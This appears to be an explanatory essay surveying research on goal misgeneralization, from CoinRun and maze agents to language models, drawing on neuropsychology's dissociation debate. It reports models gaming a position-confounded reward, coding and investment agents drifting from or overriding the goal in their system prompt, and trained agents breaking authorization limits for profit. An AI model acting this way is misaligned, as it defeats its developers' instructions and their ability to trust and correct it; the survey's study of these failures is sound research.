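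For parts of each training episode, a scripted expert that knew the order walked the route. The agent learned to follow the expert, remember the order and continue the route after the expert vanished. It received no reward for following in itself, but it was also trained to predict where the expert was. Its network has a memory and receives the reward from the previous step as an input.

Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. By the rules of the game, an agent that enters ten spheres in this way scores 1 − 9 = −8. Doing nothing or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1, and over 100 test episodes the agent did far worse than a random policy. DeepMind (2022) describes this as a failure it had not designed, and Shah wrote under *more examples of goal misgeneralization*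 that it happened without any coaxing. This failure is therefore better evidence than Monster Gridworld that such failures arise without anyone arranging them.

An agent able to learn from its penalties could have worked out a correct order after following the anti-expert for one lap. If the five spheres are A to E in their correct order, an anti-expert that visits them all must take a path such as A, C, E, B, D, because any other move would earn a point. Taking every second sphere on that path, lap after lap, gives A, E, D, C, B, which is the correct order backwards and also earns full reward.

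### Whether the agent could have explored alone

Shah and colleagues write that the agent should ideally have noticed the penalties and started to explore. But their definition also requires the agent to be capable of the intended goal, and its original developers had found that it could not solve the task alone. They tried it with four kinds of guide, and plotted one episode for each:

| The guide | The agent |
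|---|---|
| Is absent throughout | Fails to solve the task |
| Shows the right path, then leaves | Continues on the right path |
| Shows a wrong path, then leaves | Continues on the wrong path |
| Shows the right path, then a wrong one | Follows the guide onto the wrong path |

The agent's inability to explore was partly a result of how its developers trained it. They scored its use of the expert with the formula

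½ · (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo) / E,

where E is the expert's score and the other terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, for the first half only, or not at all. They made the training worlds harder when this measure rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75. Since the formula subtracts the agent's solo score, this kept the agent in worlds where it did badly alone. The version they chose for analysis averaged at least 0.8. If it never outscored the expert, its solo score was at most about a fifth of the expert's.

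A simpler agent, trained in a small, flat world with four spheres, did learn to explore. It first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the order of the spheres, and finally to find the order by trial and error without help. The developers kept their main agent from reaching that last stage because they wanted to study imitation. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* that agents trained without any expert never reached that stage and just avoided the spheres.

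The main agent therefore fails with the anti-expert partly because it lacks capability. More training might well have taught it to explore, as happened with the simpler agent, but neither team tried this. So nobody has shown that the main agent meets Shah and colleagues' own condition.

Missing skill can't be the whole explanation, because the agent could have avoided the penalties just by staying away from the spheres, which requires no exploration. In the episode in the last row of the table, the guide showed the agent the right path for 900 steps, then began to go wrong, and the agent followed it. When a guide left at that point instead, the agent carried on correctly by itself, so it was able to do what its designers intended. This is a single plotted episode, but it is better evidence of goal misgeneralization than the anti-expert test, because here the agent had the necessary skill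 and knowledge and didn't use them.

The agent's internal activity fits this. The developers found a unit in the network's memory whose activation jumps whenever the agent enters a sphere. A penalty made the jump smaller when the agent was alone, but not when the guide was present. So the penalties do reach the network, but how it processes them seems to depend on whether the guide is there. The developers observed this unit but did not alter it, so it may not influence where the agent goes.

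### A skill that a guide sets off

The guide-following agent is the hardest of the four to describe as a set of simple habits. It trained only with scripted experts, but it also follows recorded human players. It can handle four spheres after training on five, and can still find and remember the order of the spheres when up to 30% of the expert's movement is noise. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that in 1,000 trials, every correct lap the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. The agent also repeats a wrong path after the guide has gone, so it can't be relying on a reflex to stay close to whoever is in front.

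Saying that the agent has the skill to learn a path from others and the goal of reproducing it predicts all this better than any short list of cues and actions. But whether the agent relies on its memory or on watching the guide still depends on whether the guide is present. The agent therefore seems best described as having a general skill whose trigger depends on context. Bhoopchand and colleagues find the failure unsurprising, since the agent had only met near-perfect experts. They propose training it with unreliable ones so that it learns whom to follow.

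Shah and colleagues also tested this agent by flipping its view vertically. It got stuck in one place near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which they count as capability misgeneralization, like the CoinRun agents that failed when the contrast changed. This control doesn't show that the agent lost its skill and kept its goal. The flip affects everything the network computes, including where it perceives the guide and the spheres to be, and a stuck agent's behavior doesn't reveal where it was heading.

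It is also unclear whether the agent remembers an order of spheres, such as "yellow, purple, blue", or a route through particular places. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the guide disappears. An agent that had learned an order would use its skill to reach the spheres in their new positions, where nobody had led it, while one that had learned a route would go back to where the spheres used to be.

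## Language models that keep an ability but use it only in some contexts

The agents described so far acquired their targets from reward. People can also give a language model a target in its *prompt*, the text it reads before responding. Without any change to its weights, the model can then answer science questions for one person and find its way through a maze for another. This looks like better evidence of general skill than a mouse that researchers can steer to a new corner. But a model doesn't always use its abilities for the goal in its prompt, and when it does, this may be only weak evidence about any goals it acquired in training.

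### Gopher's needless question

In an early example, Shah and colleagues tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt described a computer system that evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3, asking for the values of any unknown variables before giving the answer. The prompt then gave ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. The researchers tested the model on new expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

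When an expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher generally asked for the missing values and then answered. When it had none, Gopher still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it correctly answered 8. Shah and colleagues credit Gopher with retaining the ability to question the user and do arithmetic, and they attribute to it the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

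A simple cue would explain the behaviour just as well. In all ten dialogues, the reply immediately after the expression was a question, so Gopher may have learned only to reply to an expression with a question. It can't have learned to ask exactly two questions, because it adjusted correctly to one and three unknowns.

The ten dialogues did not show what to do when there are no unknowns, but the prompt's written description of the intended goal covered that case. Gopher followed the pattern of the dialogues instead. No weights changed during the experiment, so the unintended goal is a property of Gopher combined with this prompt. Replacing one of the ten dialogues with one that has no unknowns might be enough to remove it.

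### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a model that has an ability but uses it only in some contexts. They took multiple-choice questions from a standard test called ARC-Easy and put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of each. The questions under the two labels were identical. They then defined two policies:

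| Policy | Questions labelled A | Questions labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | answers correctly | refuses |
| Bob | refuses | answers correctly |

Every reply begins with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", which shows which policy is active. The experiment had two stages:

1. The researchers wrote four replies to each of 375 questions, one for each combination of policy and label. They trained Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model, to imitate these 1,500 replies. Afterwards it replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. When the researchers supplied the opening words themselves, the model continued with the matching policy.
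2. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all labelled A. It earned a reward for each correct answer and nothing for using either name.

After the second stage, the model almost always replied as Alice. Averaged over five random seeds, its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on questions labelled B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

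Barzdukas and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a mixture of policies:

π_w(y | x) = Σ_i w_i · π_i(y | x).

Here π_i(y | x) is the probability that policy *i* gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and the weights w_i, which add up to 1, are the probabilities of using each policy. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 60% of questions right when they answer. The model's accuracy is then 0.6 · w_Alice under label A and 0.6 · w_Bob under label B. With equal weights, both are 0.30. Reward training under label A favours a larger w_Alice, which shrinks w_Bob by the same amount. When w_Alice reaches 1, accuracy is 0.60 under label A and 0 under label B. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if training adjusts only the weights, the weight of every policy that gets less reward than the best one tends to zero.

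The measured starting accuracy of 0.40 is higher than this calculation predicts. Those tests always took the model's most probable next word, which apparently exaggerated small imbalances between the two names. In preliminary tests that drew words according to their probabilities, accuracy under label A rose from 0.30 to 0.60, as the formula predicts.

The model still answers the same questions when they carry the other label, so its accuracy fell to zero under label B because it stopped using its knowledge there, not because it lost the ability. Its final accuracy of 63% is also close to the 65.1% that the original Gemma model scored before this training.

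The CoinRun agent learned its skill and its target together, from the same reward. Gemma could already answer the questions, and training added rules for when to answer as Alice or Bob. This knowledge is fairly general, but each rule depends entirely on context because it ties a response to an arbitrary label.

However, the researchers built this conditional structure into the model, so the experiment shows that a model can work this way and how reward training then affects it, but not that ordinary training produces such models. The names also make it unusually easy for the network to switch between behaviors, because once "I am Alice" is in the text, every later word can depend on it. The formula describes the model's replies but does not show that Alice and Bob occupy different parts of the network.

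### Correct reasoning and the wrong letter

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. They trained ten models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 1,266 of these questions, with the correct answer always at option A. They did not deliberately build a conditional policy into the models. They trained comparison models on the same questions with the answer positions shuffled, then tested the models on 135 new questions, also shuffled.

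Every reward in the biased training was correct, but always choosing A received the same reward as solving the problem. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the shuffled test fell from 0.82 to 0.31, where guessing would give 0.25, and its share of A answers rose from 0.26 to 0.94. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B mostly kept solving the problems. Llama 3.1 8B is larger than Qwen2.5 7B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

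Many of the models that chose A still worked out the right answer first. On a problem about how much more one juice box costs than another, a biased Qwen2.5 3B model correctly calculated $11 − $9 = $2, which was option D, and then answered A. Mishra and colleagues counted such cases with a strict check that compared the last number in the model's reasoning with the correct answer, and separately by having a second language model judge whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the share of all test questions on which the reasoning was right but the chosen option was wrong.

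| Model | Check | Shuffled training | Correct answer always at A | After 200 further steps of shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | last number | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| | judge | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | last number | 0% | 19.3% | 0% |
| | judge | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | last number | 0.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% |
| | judge | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | last number | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
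| | judge | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |

The two checks give very different estimates of how common this is, but both show a large increase in the first three models. This is unusually direct evidence of behavioural separation, because a single reply contains both the skill and the failure to use it for the intended goal. In CoinRun, by contrast, nobody could tell from a missed coin whether the agent could have fetched it.

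A model that keeps its mathematical skill but simply writes "A" is weaker evidence that a skill can serve a different goal, because writing "A" requires no arithmetic. The CoinRun agent does need its jumping skill to reach the end of the level.

The order of training may have encouraged this split. The models gave only a letter in the first stage, gave the letter before their reasoning in the second, and gave their reasoning first only in the last stage. By then, a model could already have learned to choose A without reasoning first, and the reward never depended on whether the reasoning and the letter agreed.

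Further training returned Qwen2.5 3B almost to normal, but two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects. Mishra and colleagues also asked the 1.5B model to choose between earning money by killing people and by honest work. After biased training, it chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This shows that the model was choosing by position and had no preference for the harmful answer. After the further training, it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A.

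### Goals written as sentences

These models learned the wrong rule from reward, a step that a written goal might avoid. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make this argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* about *language agents*, programs that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences. The designers of such an agent can write down that it should collect the coin, even if every coin so far has been at the end of a level. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, unlike the agents that kept gathering keys and shields, language agents can tell apart features that always occur together and can reliably distinguish ends from means.

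A language agent's goal is separable in at least one sense, because anyone can edit the sentence that states it without changing the network, much as one could change the flight-booking assistant's three weights. But the assistant's program guarantees what each weight does, whereas a sentence affects behaviour only through a trained network. Gopher's prompt shows that a correct sentence may not produce the intended behaviour.

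*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests how well a written goal works in a task similar to the cheese mazes. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach the goal square, one move at a time. In 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% in 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The cheese-seeking mouse was much harder to direct to places far from its usual route. In this respect, the language model's skill is more general, although all its goals were still locations to reach.

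When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, one with a key on it. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs, while a model unaffected by keys might do so about half the time.

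The researchers suggest that training on text about games taught the model to associate keys with progress, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override this association. The detours are better evidence for this than the choice of route, since collecting a key is harmless when it adds no steps. The result counts against the claim that language agents reliably distinguish ends from means. The model's tendency to collect keys is much weaker than that of the key-hoarding agent that Langosco and colleagues trained.

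### Weak ability or a missing goal

In the same study, the researchers warn that a lack of ability can look like a lack of a goal. They had also tried grids in which most squares stayed hidden until the model came near them. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and returned to known dead ends. Even GPT-5.1, a far stronger model, kept returning to dead ends, and its reasoning focused on the next step and hardly considered earlier moves. Someone who measured only whether the models reached the goal might conclude that neither was trying to. The researchers left these grids out of the main study because they couldn't tell a lack of ability from a lack of a goal.

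In the fully visible grids, the researchers compared the model's mistakes with a map that a probe reconstructed from its activations. On average, the probe placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls. An average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many errors come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

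That conclusion is plausible, but the figure overstates the support for it. Some wrong moves would fit the reconstructed grid by chance, because up to two of the four possible moves can be optimal on an open grid. Across all moves, the model's choices fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the probe missed some of the information the model used.

The researchers also did not show that the reconstructed map controls the model's moves. They replaced activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was elsewhere, but this changed the moves only when they did it in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. By contrast, Mini and colleagues could often redirect the mouse by changing one activation. Moving the goal in a prompt is easy, but there is less evidence that goals and capabilities are separate inside this language model than inside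 the mouse.

Another way to distinguish the two explanations, already suggested for the coloured-shape mazes, is to measure an ability separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score).

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement is noisy. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a single block's height when that is its only task. They then simulate the tower it would build if it made full use of this ability, with errors of the same size. If random choice gave a tower of 15 cm, the simulation 18 cm and the model itself 16.5 cm, the model's goal-directedness would be 0.5.

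Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of 1. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task, and prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. This is consistent with an ability that depends on context, but the cause need not be a weak goal. Measuring carefully in the middle of a longer job may be an ability in itself, and testing the parts separately would not show whether a model lacks it.

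### How context changes the goal pursued

In longer tasks, a model's context also contains a record of what it has done so far. *Goal drift* occurs when an agent gradually departs from the goal in its *system prompt*, the part of the prompt that holds the developer's standing instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt instructed the model to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to reduce emissions. The drift score was

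0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget,

so it runs from 0 for perfect adherence to 1 for complete drift.

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, drifted under this pressure, while the newer models' drift stayed close to 0 for all 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for 10 steps with the profit goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it.

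A high drift score can reflect the stocks a model inherited more than the choices it makes. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini had to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit, before a newer model took over. Many of the newer models put all new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. If a fund inherits $80 million in the wrong stocks and $20 million in the right ones, then invests another $20 million correctly, its drift score falls only from 0.80 to 0.67, although every new purchase fits the goal. Menon and colleagues still count this as drift because the system prompt required the model to use its whole budget. But some drift may come from misunderstanding the prompt. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini drifted under a vaguer prompt but not when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

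The researchers also changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, but standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. Brown and Young's agents also kept pursuing an earlier target, but that tendency was stored in their weights during training, while in these models it depended on the text of the earlier steps.

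These results make the written goal look less like a separate component. A model responds to its whole context, where the goal is one sentence among many pages of example behavior. The influence of those examples also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the goal was to put insured patients first, most models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift. The researchers suspect this is because sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

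### What a prompt reveals about training

When a model puts insured patients first because its prompt requires it, the behavior is at most evidence of a general tendency to follow instructions, which developers train for. It doesn't show that the model has a goal of favoring insured patients. Evidence about other trained goals has to come from cases where the prompt leaves the choice open or conflicts with those goals.

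One possible case is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that it had learned to be informative whatever the question, because few of its training questions were harmful. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have favoured the advice.

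Goldstein and Levinstein say in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that attributing desires to language models depends on whether the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but leave the question open.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether values that training might have instilled remain stable when prompts oppose them. Their agents completed 12 programming tasks under an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security, while the code contained comments favouring the other value. The researchers then swapped the two values. An agent that breaks one instruction more readily than its reverse seems to have a preference of its own.

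GPT-5 mini showed the clearest asymmetry. When told to favour efficiency, it complied at first, but by the ninth task it had broken the instruction in favour of security in every run. It resisted drifting from security towards efficiency. The same model reliably kept to the profit goal in the investment fund, but that did not mean it would follow every system prompt. Grok Code Fast 1 had a different bias and abandoned privacy when comments argued for more useful data.

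GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly failed to write passwords into the code as instructed, even when there were no comments against doing so. A second model that checked for deliberate violations did not confirm these cases, and Saebo and colleagues think they may have been lapses.

The comments also make the result harder to interpret, because some claimed to report security reviews or legal warnings. An agent that only wanted to serve its employer might take such a warning as evidence of what the employer now wanted. Comments in favour of efficiency had much less effect, but an employer might well consider a security breach worse than slow software. To distinguish a trained preference from a reasonable guess about the employer's wishes, researchers could state in the system prompt that the security team had reviewed and approved the faster method. An agent that was guessing should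 then comply, while one with a preference of its own might continue to choose security.

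## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main experiments. "New agents" marks results that came from training a fresh network rather than redirecting an existing one.

| Case | Changed at test | Kept as in training | Measure of skill | What broke the skill | What changed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | position of the coin | start, obstacles, graphics | reaching the end alive | altered contrast | random coins in 2% of levels (new agents); brief retraining |
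| Cheese maze | position of the cheese | start at bottom left, narrow passages | probability of each correct step | random changes to activations | one edited activation |
| Yellow line | colour and shape of the objects | small mazes without dead ends | steps to either object | lines in a single colour channel, for some agents | random seed (new agents) |
| Coloured shapes | pairs of objects, some of them new | same kind of maze | no separate measure | unclear; many runs reached neither object | second stage of training |
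| Keys and chests | more keys than chests | look of keys and chests | keys collected | not tested | not tested |
| Monsters and shields | monsters gone | open grid, same objects | apples and shields collected | not tested | longer training episodes (new agents) |
| Trees | fewer trees, because of the agent's own cutting | grid and rules | cutting compared with a greedy policy | not tested | further training after the collapse |
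| Guide-following | a guide that goes wrong | kind of world, presence of a guide | keeping up with the guide | upside-down view | the path the guide showed |
| Gopher | no unknown variables | format of the dialogue | correct final answers | not tested | not tested |
| Alice and Bob | label on the question | the question itself | accuracy under the rewarded label | nothing tried | reward under one label |
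| Always-A models | position of the correct answer | type of problem | correct written reasoning | not tested | shuffled training, for some models |
| Grid with a written goal | a useless key, larger grids | text format | share of optimal moves | hidden squares | goal square named in the prompt |

Most of these tests, like moving the coin in CoinRun, change what identifies the target but not what the skill depends on. For instance, putting a different label on a science question doesn't change the science needed to answer it. When researchers did change something the skill relied on, by altering the contrast in CoinRun or flipping the guide-following agent's view, the skill broke. Skills therefore look more robust than goals partly because of what the experimenters chose to change.

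Agents can keep their restraint as well as their skill when a test changes only surface details. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained agents on tasks with limits on what they were authorized to do, then tested them on a version with the same underlying rules but different entities, documents and tool expressions. Agents trained only to do the tasks got more authorized work done in the new version, but also broke the limits for profit more often. Agents with safety training broke the limits less and still did useful work. Their violations also stayed lower on other new tasks, even when each account had a separate allowance instead of the single overall allowance used in training. These results don't fit a general rule that capabilities carry over and intended goals don't.

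### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have long debated what they can infer when one ability survives and another fails. If brain damage leaves a patient much better at one task than at another, they call it a *single dissociation*. If a second patient has the opposite pattern, the two patients together form a *double dissociation*. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives the example of two patients with reading problems. KT could read every regular word and every invented word, but only 47% of irregular words. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. The traditional inference is that reading uses separate modules, one for known words and one for pronunciation rules, and that each patient had damage to a different module.

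A single dissociation is much weaker evidence, because one task may just be harder than the other, as fetching coins may be in CoinRun.

Goal misgeneralization is a single dissociation, since the skill score stays high while the score for the intended goal falls. No experiment in the table produced the opposite pattern, in which an agent clearly still tries to reach the coin but can no longer clear the obstacles. The CoinRun agents that failed when the contrast changed don't qualify, because nobody could tell where they were heading. The yellow-line agents come closest. Some pairs were equally skilled but chose different lines, while others preferred the same colour but differed in how well they retained their skill.

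Even a complete double dissociation wouldn't establish that an agent has separate parts for its goal and its skill. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found one in an artificial network that had no separable components. It was a model of a reading disorder in which one patient read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. The network had learned to pronounce 40 words by first working out their meanings from their letters. Its connections included:

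- *feed-forward* connections, which led from the letters towards the meaning;
- *clean-up* connections, which helped the network settle on the correct meaning.

Removing feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and removing clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the clean-up connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but to different degrees.

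Bullinaria accepts this result and thinks the only disagreement is whether to call the two damaged places "modules". According to Bullinaria, small networks can also produce convincing double dissociations by accident, because a single unit may matter so much that it acts as a module alone. Many of these dissociations disappear in networks with more units, which is a reason to be careful about generalizing from very small agents.

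Selecting unusual networks creates a similar problem. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and mechanism, and explains them as the expected tails of a bell curve of performance. The outliers that Ramanauskas and Şimşek picked from 512 agents may also be extremes of ordinary variation. If so, they wouldn't imply that the agents have separate parts for goal and skill.

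Chater, who worked with Bullinaria on these simulations, concludes that double dissociation is not, in general, a reliable way to reveal cognitive structure. A particular pattern of deficits can still be a problem for a given theory, so each case has to be judged on its merits.

The inference is weaker still when applied to trained agents, because moving a coin changes only what the agent sees, while brain damage changes the system itself. Editing the cheese-seeking mouse's activations is closer to causing a lesion. But even if one edit moved the mouse's target and another impaired its steering, both edited places might contribute to both functions, as in Plaut's network. To rule this out, researchers would have to check that each edit left the other function intact across many mazes and targets, including difficult ones.

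### Varied obstacles and one position for the coin

The training may explain the pattern. The CoinRun agent learned from 100,000 arrangements of obstacles, so it had to cope with new arrangements to score well, but the coin was always in the same position. Gopher's ten example dialogues all had exactly two unknowns. The guide-following agent trained in varied worlds but only with near-perfect guides, and the always-A models solved 1,266 different problems with the correct answer always in the same place.

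We would expect an agent to cope with new versions of whatever varied in its training, and to cope badly when something that never varied changes. We would expect this both of an agent that searches for ways to reach a stored goal and of one that is a bundle of heuristics, so we can't tell from the results in the table which kind of agent training produced.

An experiment with the variation reversed would be more informative. Researchers could train an agent on a single arrangement of obstacles with the coin in many different places, then change the obstacles. If the agent still headed for the coin but ran into the unfamiliar obstacles, the result would supply the missing half of the double dissociation and show that an agent can keep the intended goal while losing a skill when training varies the goal's location. None of the experiments in the table did this, though the effect of randomizing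 the coin in 2% of levels suggests that even a little variety in the target makes a large difference.

Narrow training can do more than leave the choice between two targets open. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if a model is a mixture of fixed policies, and two of them earn the maximum reward, training widens the lead of whichever had the larger share at the start. In their model, each policy's share is

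w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j),

and training changes η_i at the rate w_i · (r_i − R), where r_i is the policy's average reward and R is the average reward of the whole mixture. If two policies have the same r_i, the one with the larger share therefore grows faster.

Suppose an untrained agent follows "run right" 30% of the time and "go to the coin" 20% of the time, and otherwise moves uselessly and earns nothing. In training, both policies always earn a reward of 1. By the time the useless moves have dropped to 1%, the agent follows "run right" about 82% of the time and "go to the coin" about 17%. The ratio between them has gone from 3:2 to almost 5:1, although "run right" never earned more than "go to the coin".

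These numbers are only an illustration, because a real network isn't a mixture of fixed policies. But they show how a slight initial tendency could become a strong and consistent preference. The calculation doesn't depend on how either policy works internally, so a strong preference for the wrong target is no evidence of a stored goal.

### Why better planning can make a wrong goal worse

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that it matters whether an agent's goal or its capabilities have failed, because something that fixes one failure can aggravate the other. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models. A *transition model* predicts which state will follow from the current state and an action. A *reward model* predicts how much reward each state will bring. One such agent, PlaNet, chooses its actions as follows:

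1. It infers the current state from what it has observed.
2. It generates many possible sequences of actions.
3. It uses the transition model to predict where each sequence would lead.
4. It uses the reward model to estimate the total reward along the way.
5. It refines the sequences, guided by these estimates, before it acts.

If an agent's reward model is wrong, improving its transition model can lower the true reward it earns. Suppose the reward model gives a high score to a place where the true reward is −10, while staying put would earn 0. With a poor transition model, the agent reaches the place in 20% of attempts and averages a true reward of −2. With a better one, it gets there in 90% of attempts and averages −9. If the place's true reward were +10, the same improvement would raise the average from 2 to 9.

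The argument works for this planner because the prediction model can improve while the reward model stays the same, and because better predictions help the agent reach whatever the reward model scores highly. But the two models aren't fully separate, since both use a state that a third learned model infers from the observations. If further training changed how that third model represented coins and walls, the reward model's scores could change too.

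Most of the agents in the table are single networks trained as a whole. For the argument to apply to them in the same way, a network would have to predict the outcomes of its actions, choose actions by evaluating those outcomes, and keep the same standard of evaluation as its predictions improved. Nothing guarantees that a bundle of heuristics would meet the last condition. For example, further training that made the CoinRun agent better at jumping could also change when and in which direction it jumps.

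Ngo and colleagues extend the idea of an internally represented goal to networks that have learned something equivalent to a reward model without having a separate component for it. They say that how far existing networks plan towards such goals is an important open question. They cite evidence that some networks have some of the abilities this would require. Some navigation networks have representations that help them plan routes, and some car-racing agents learned to predict the results of their actions without being trained to. But an agent can predict outcomes without choosing its actions by comparing them, so these findings don't show that existing networks plan towards internally represented goals.

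They reply that they don't need to settle what existing networks do, because they expect goal-directed planning to become much more common. Planning makes good use of limited data and helps with long tasks, so developers will probably build networks that can do it. This seems plausible, but it is a prediction about more capable systems, and the experiments with small agents provide little evidence for or against it.

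Ngo and colleagues also expect some goals to carry over very well to new situations. InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French, which suggests to them that it had learned a representation of obedience that didn't depend on the language. If they are right, a goal that an agent represents in general terms may carry over as widely as its other knowledge, and goals aren't inherently less likely to carry over than skills.

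Part of their warning applies even without an internal division between capabilities and goals. Barnett's imaginary lander has no reward model, yet more precise thrusters would make it hit the red crater more reliably. The harm from extra competence depends on which wrong target the agent pursues. Extra competence brought the guide-following agent repeated penalties, but it probably helped the CoinRun agent collect a few extra coins.

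The keys-and-chests agent, Ngo and colleagues' main example of goal misgeneralization, is a poor illustration of a planner, because a planner with a good transition model would have predicted that it could never reach the key icons in its own inventory display.

### Planners that choose their own targets

Judging whether a target is reachable is a skill in itself. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents in which one part proposes target states during planning and the agent then plans how to reach them. Zhao found that most of these agents accepted the targets they generated without checking them, even when the targets were impossible, and often behaved erratically while pursuing them.

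The thesis distinguishes permanently infeasible targets from temporarily infeasible ones. In keys-and-chests, touching an icon in the inventory display would be permanently infeasible, while opening a chest would be infeasible until the agent had a key. To handle both kinds, Zhao added a learned *feasibility evaluator*, which estimates whether the agent can reach a proposed target and lets the agent reject targets it can't reach. The evaluator significantly improved the performance of several kinds of planning agent.

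These agents have one part that proposes targets and others that pursue them, so their goals and capabilities are largely separate by design. But where an agent heads still depends on how well its evaluator predicts which targets it can reach. If an agent kept walking towards an icon it couldn't reach, an observer might conclude that it had a strange goal. A better evaluator could send it somewhere else without any change to its reward or to the part that proposes targets.

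A feasibility evaluator can also fail in new situations, like any other learned skill. If it learned mostly from targets the agent had reached, it would have seen few impossible ones and could badly misjudge them. The resulting failure would look like a goal problem but be caused by a missing capability. Even if such an agent's goals and capabilities were separate internally, an observer might not be able to tell which of them caused a given mistake.

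### Do general agents need a single goal?

Small agents with narrow training may be able to manage with heuristics alone. Writers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, debated whether more general agents could too. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) had criticized the idea of a "wrapper-mind", an agent in which an outer layer with one fixed goal directs all the other abilities. In nostalgebraist's view, human capabilities are more like general tools that people can apply to many subgoals, with no fixed goal directing them.

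The exchange in *in defense of wrapper minds* contains a strong version of the case for heuristics. A network might learn a rule such as "if the circle detector fires, favour moving right". It would then respond to round things in ways that earn reward, without representing the reward. Saying that such a network pursues the reward imperfectly would be misleading, because reward plays no part in its decisions. A critic of wrapper-minds adds that an agent may save space by storing goals like "win this game of Go" for the situations where they apply, instead of representing a general reward function and working out what it requires in each situation.

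This version of the heuristic view can explain sophisticated behavior. An agent may have thousands of such responses, which can compete with or reinforce each other. Its choices may still look consistent enough to fit a ranking, as the choices of Brown and Young's agents mostly did. The view also fits the cheese-seeking mouse, which seems to pursue different things depending on where it is.

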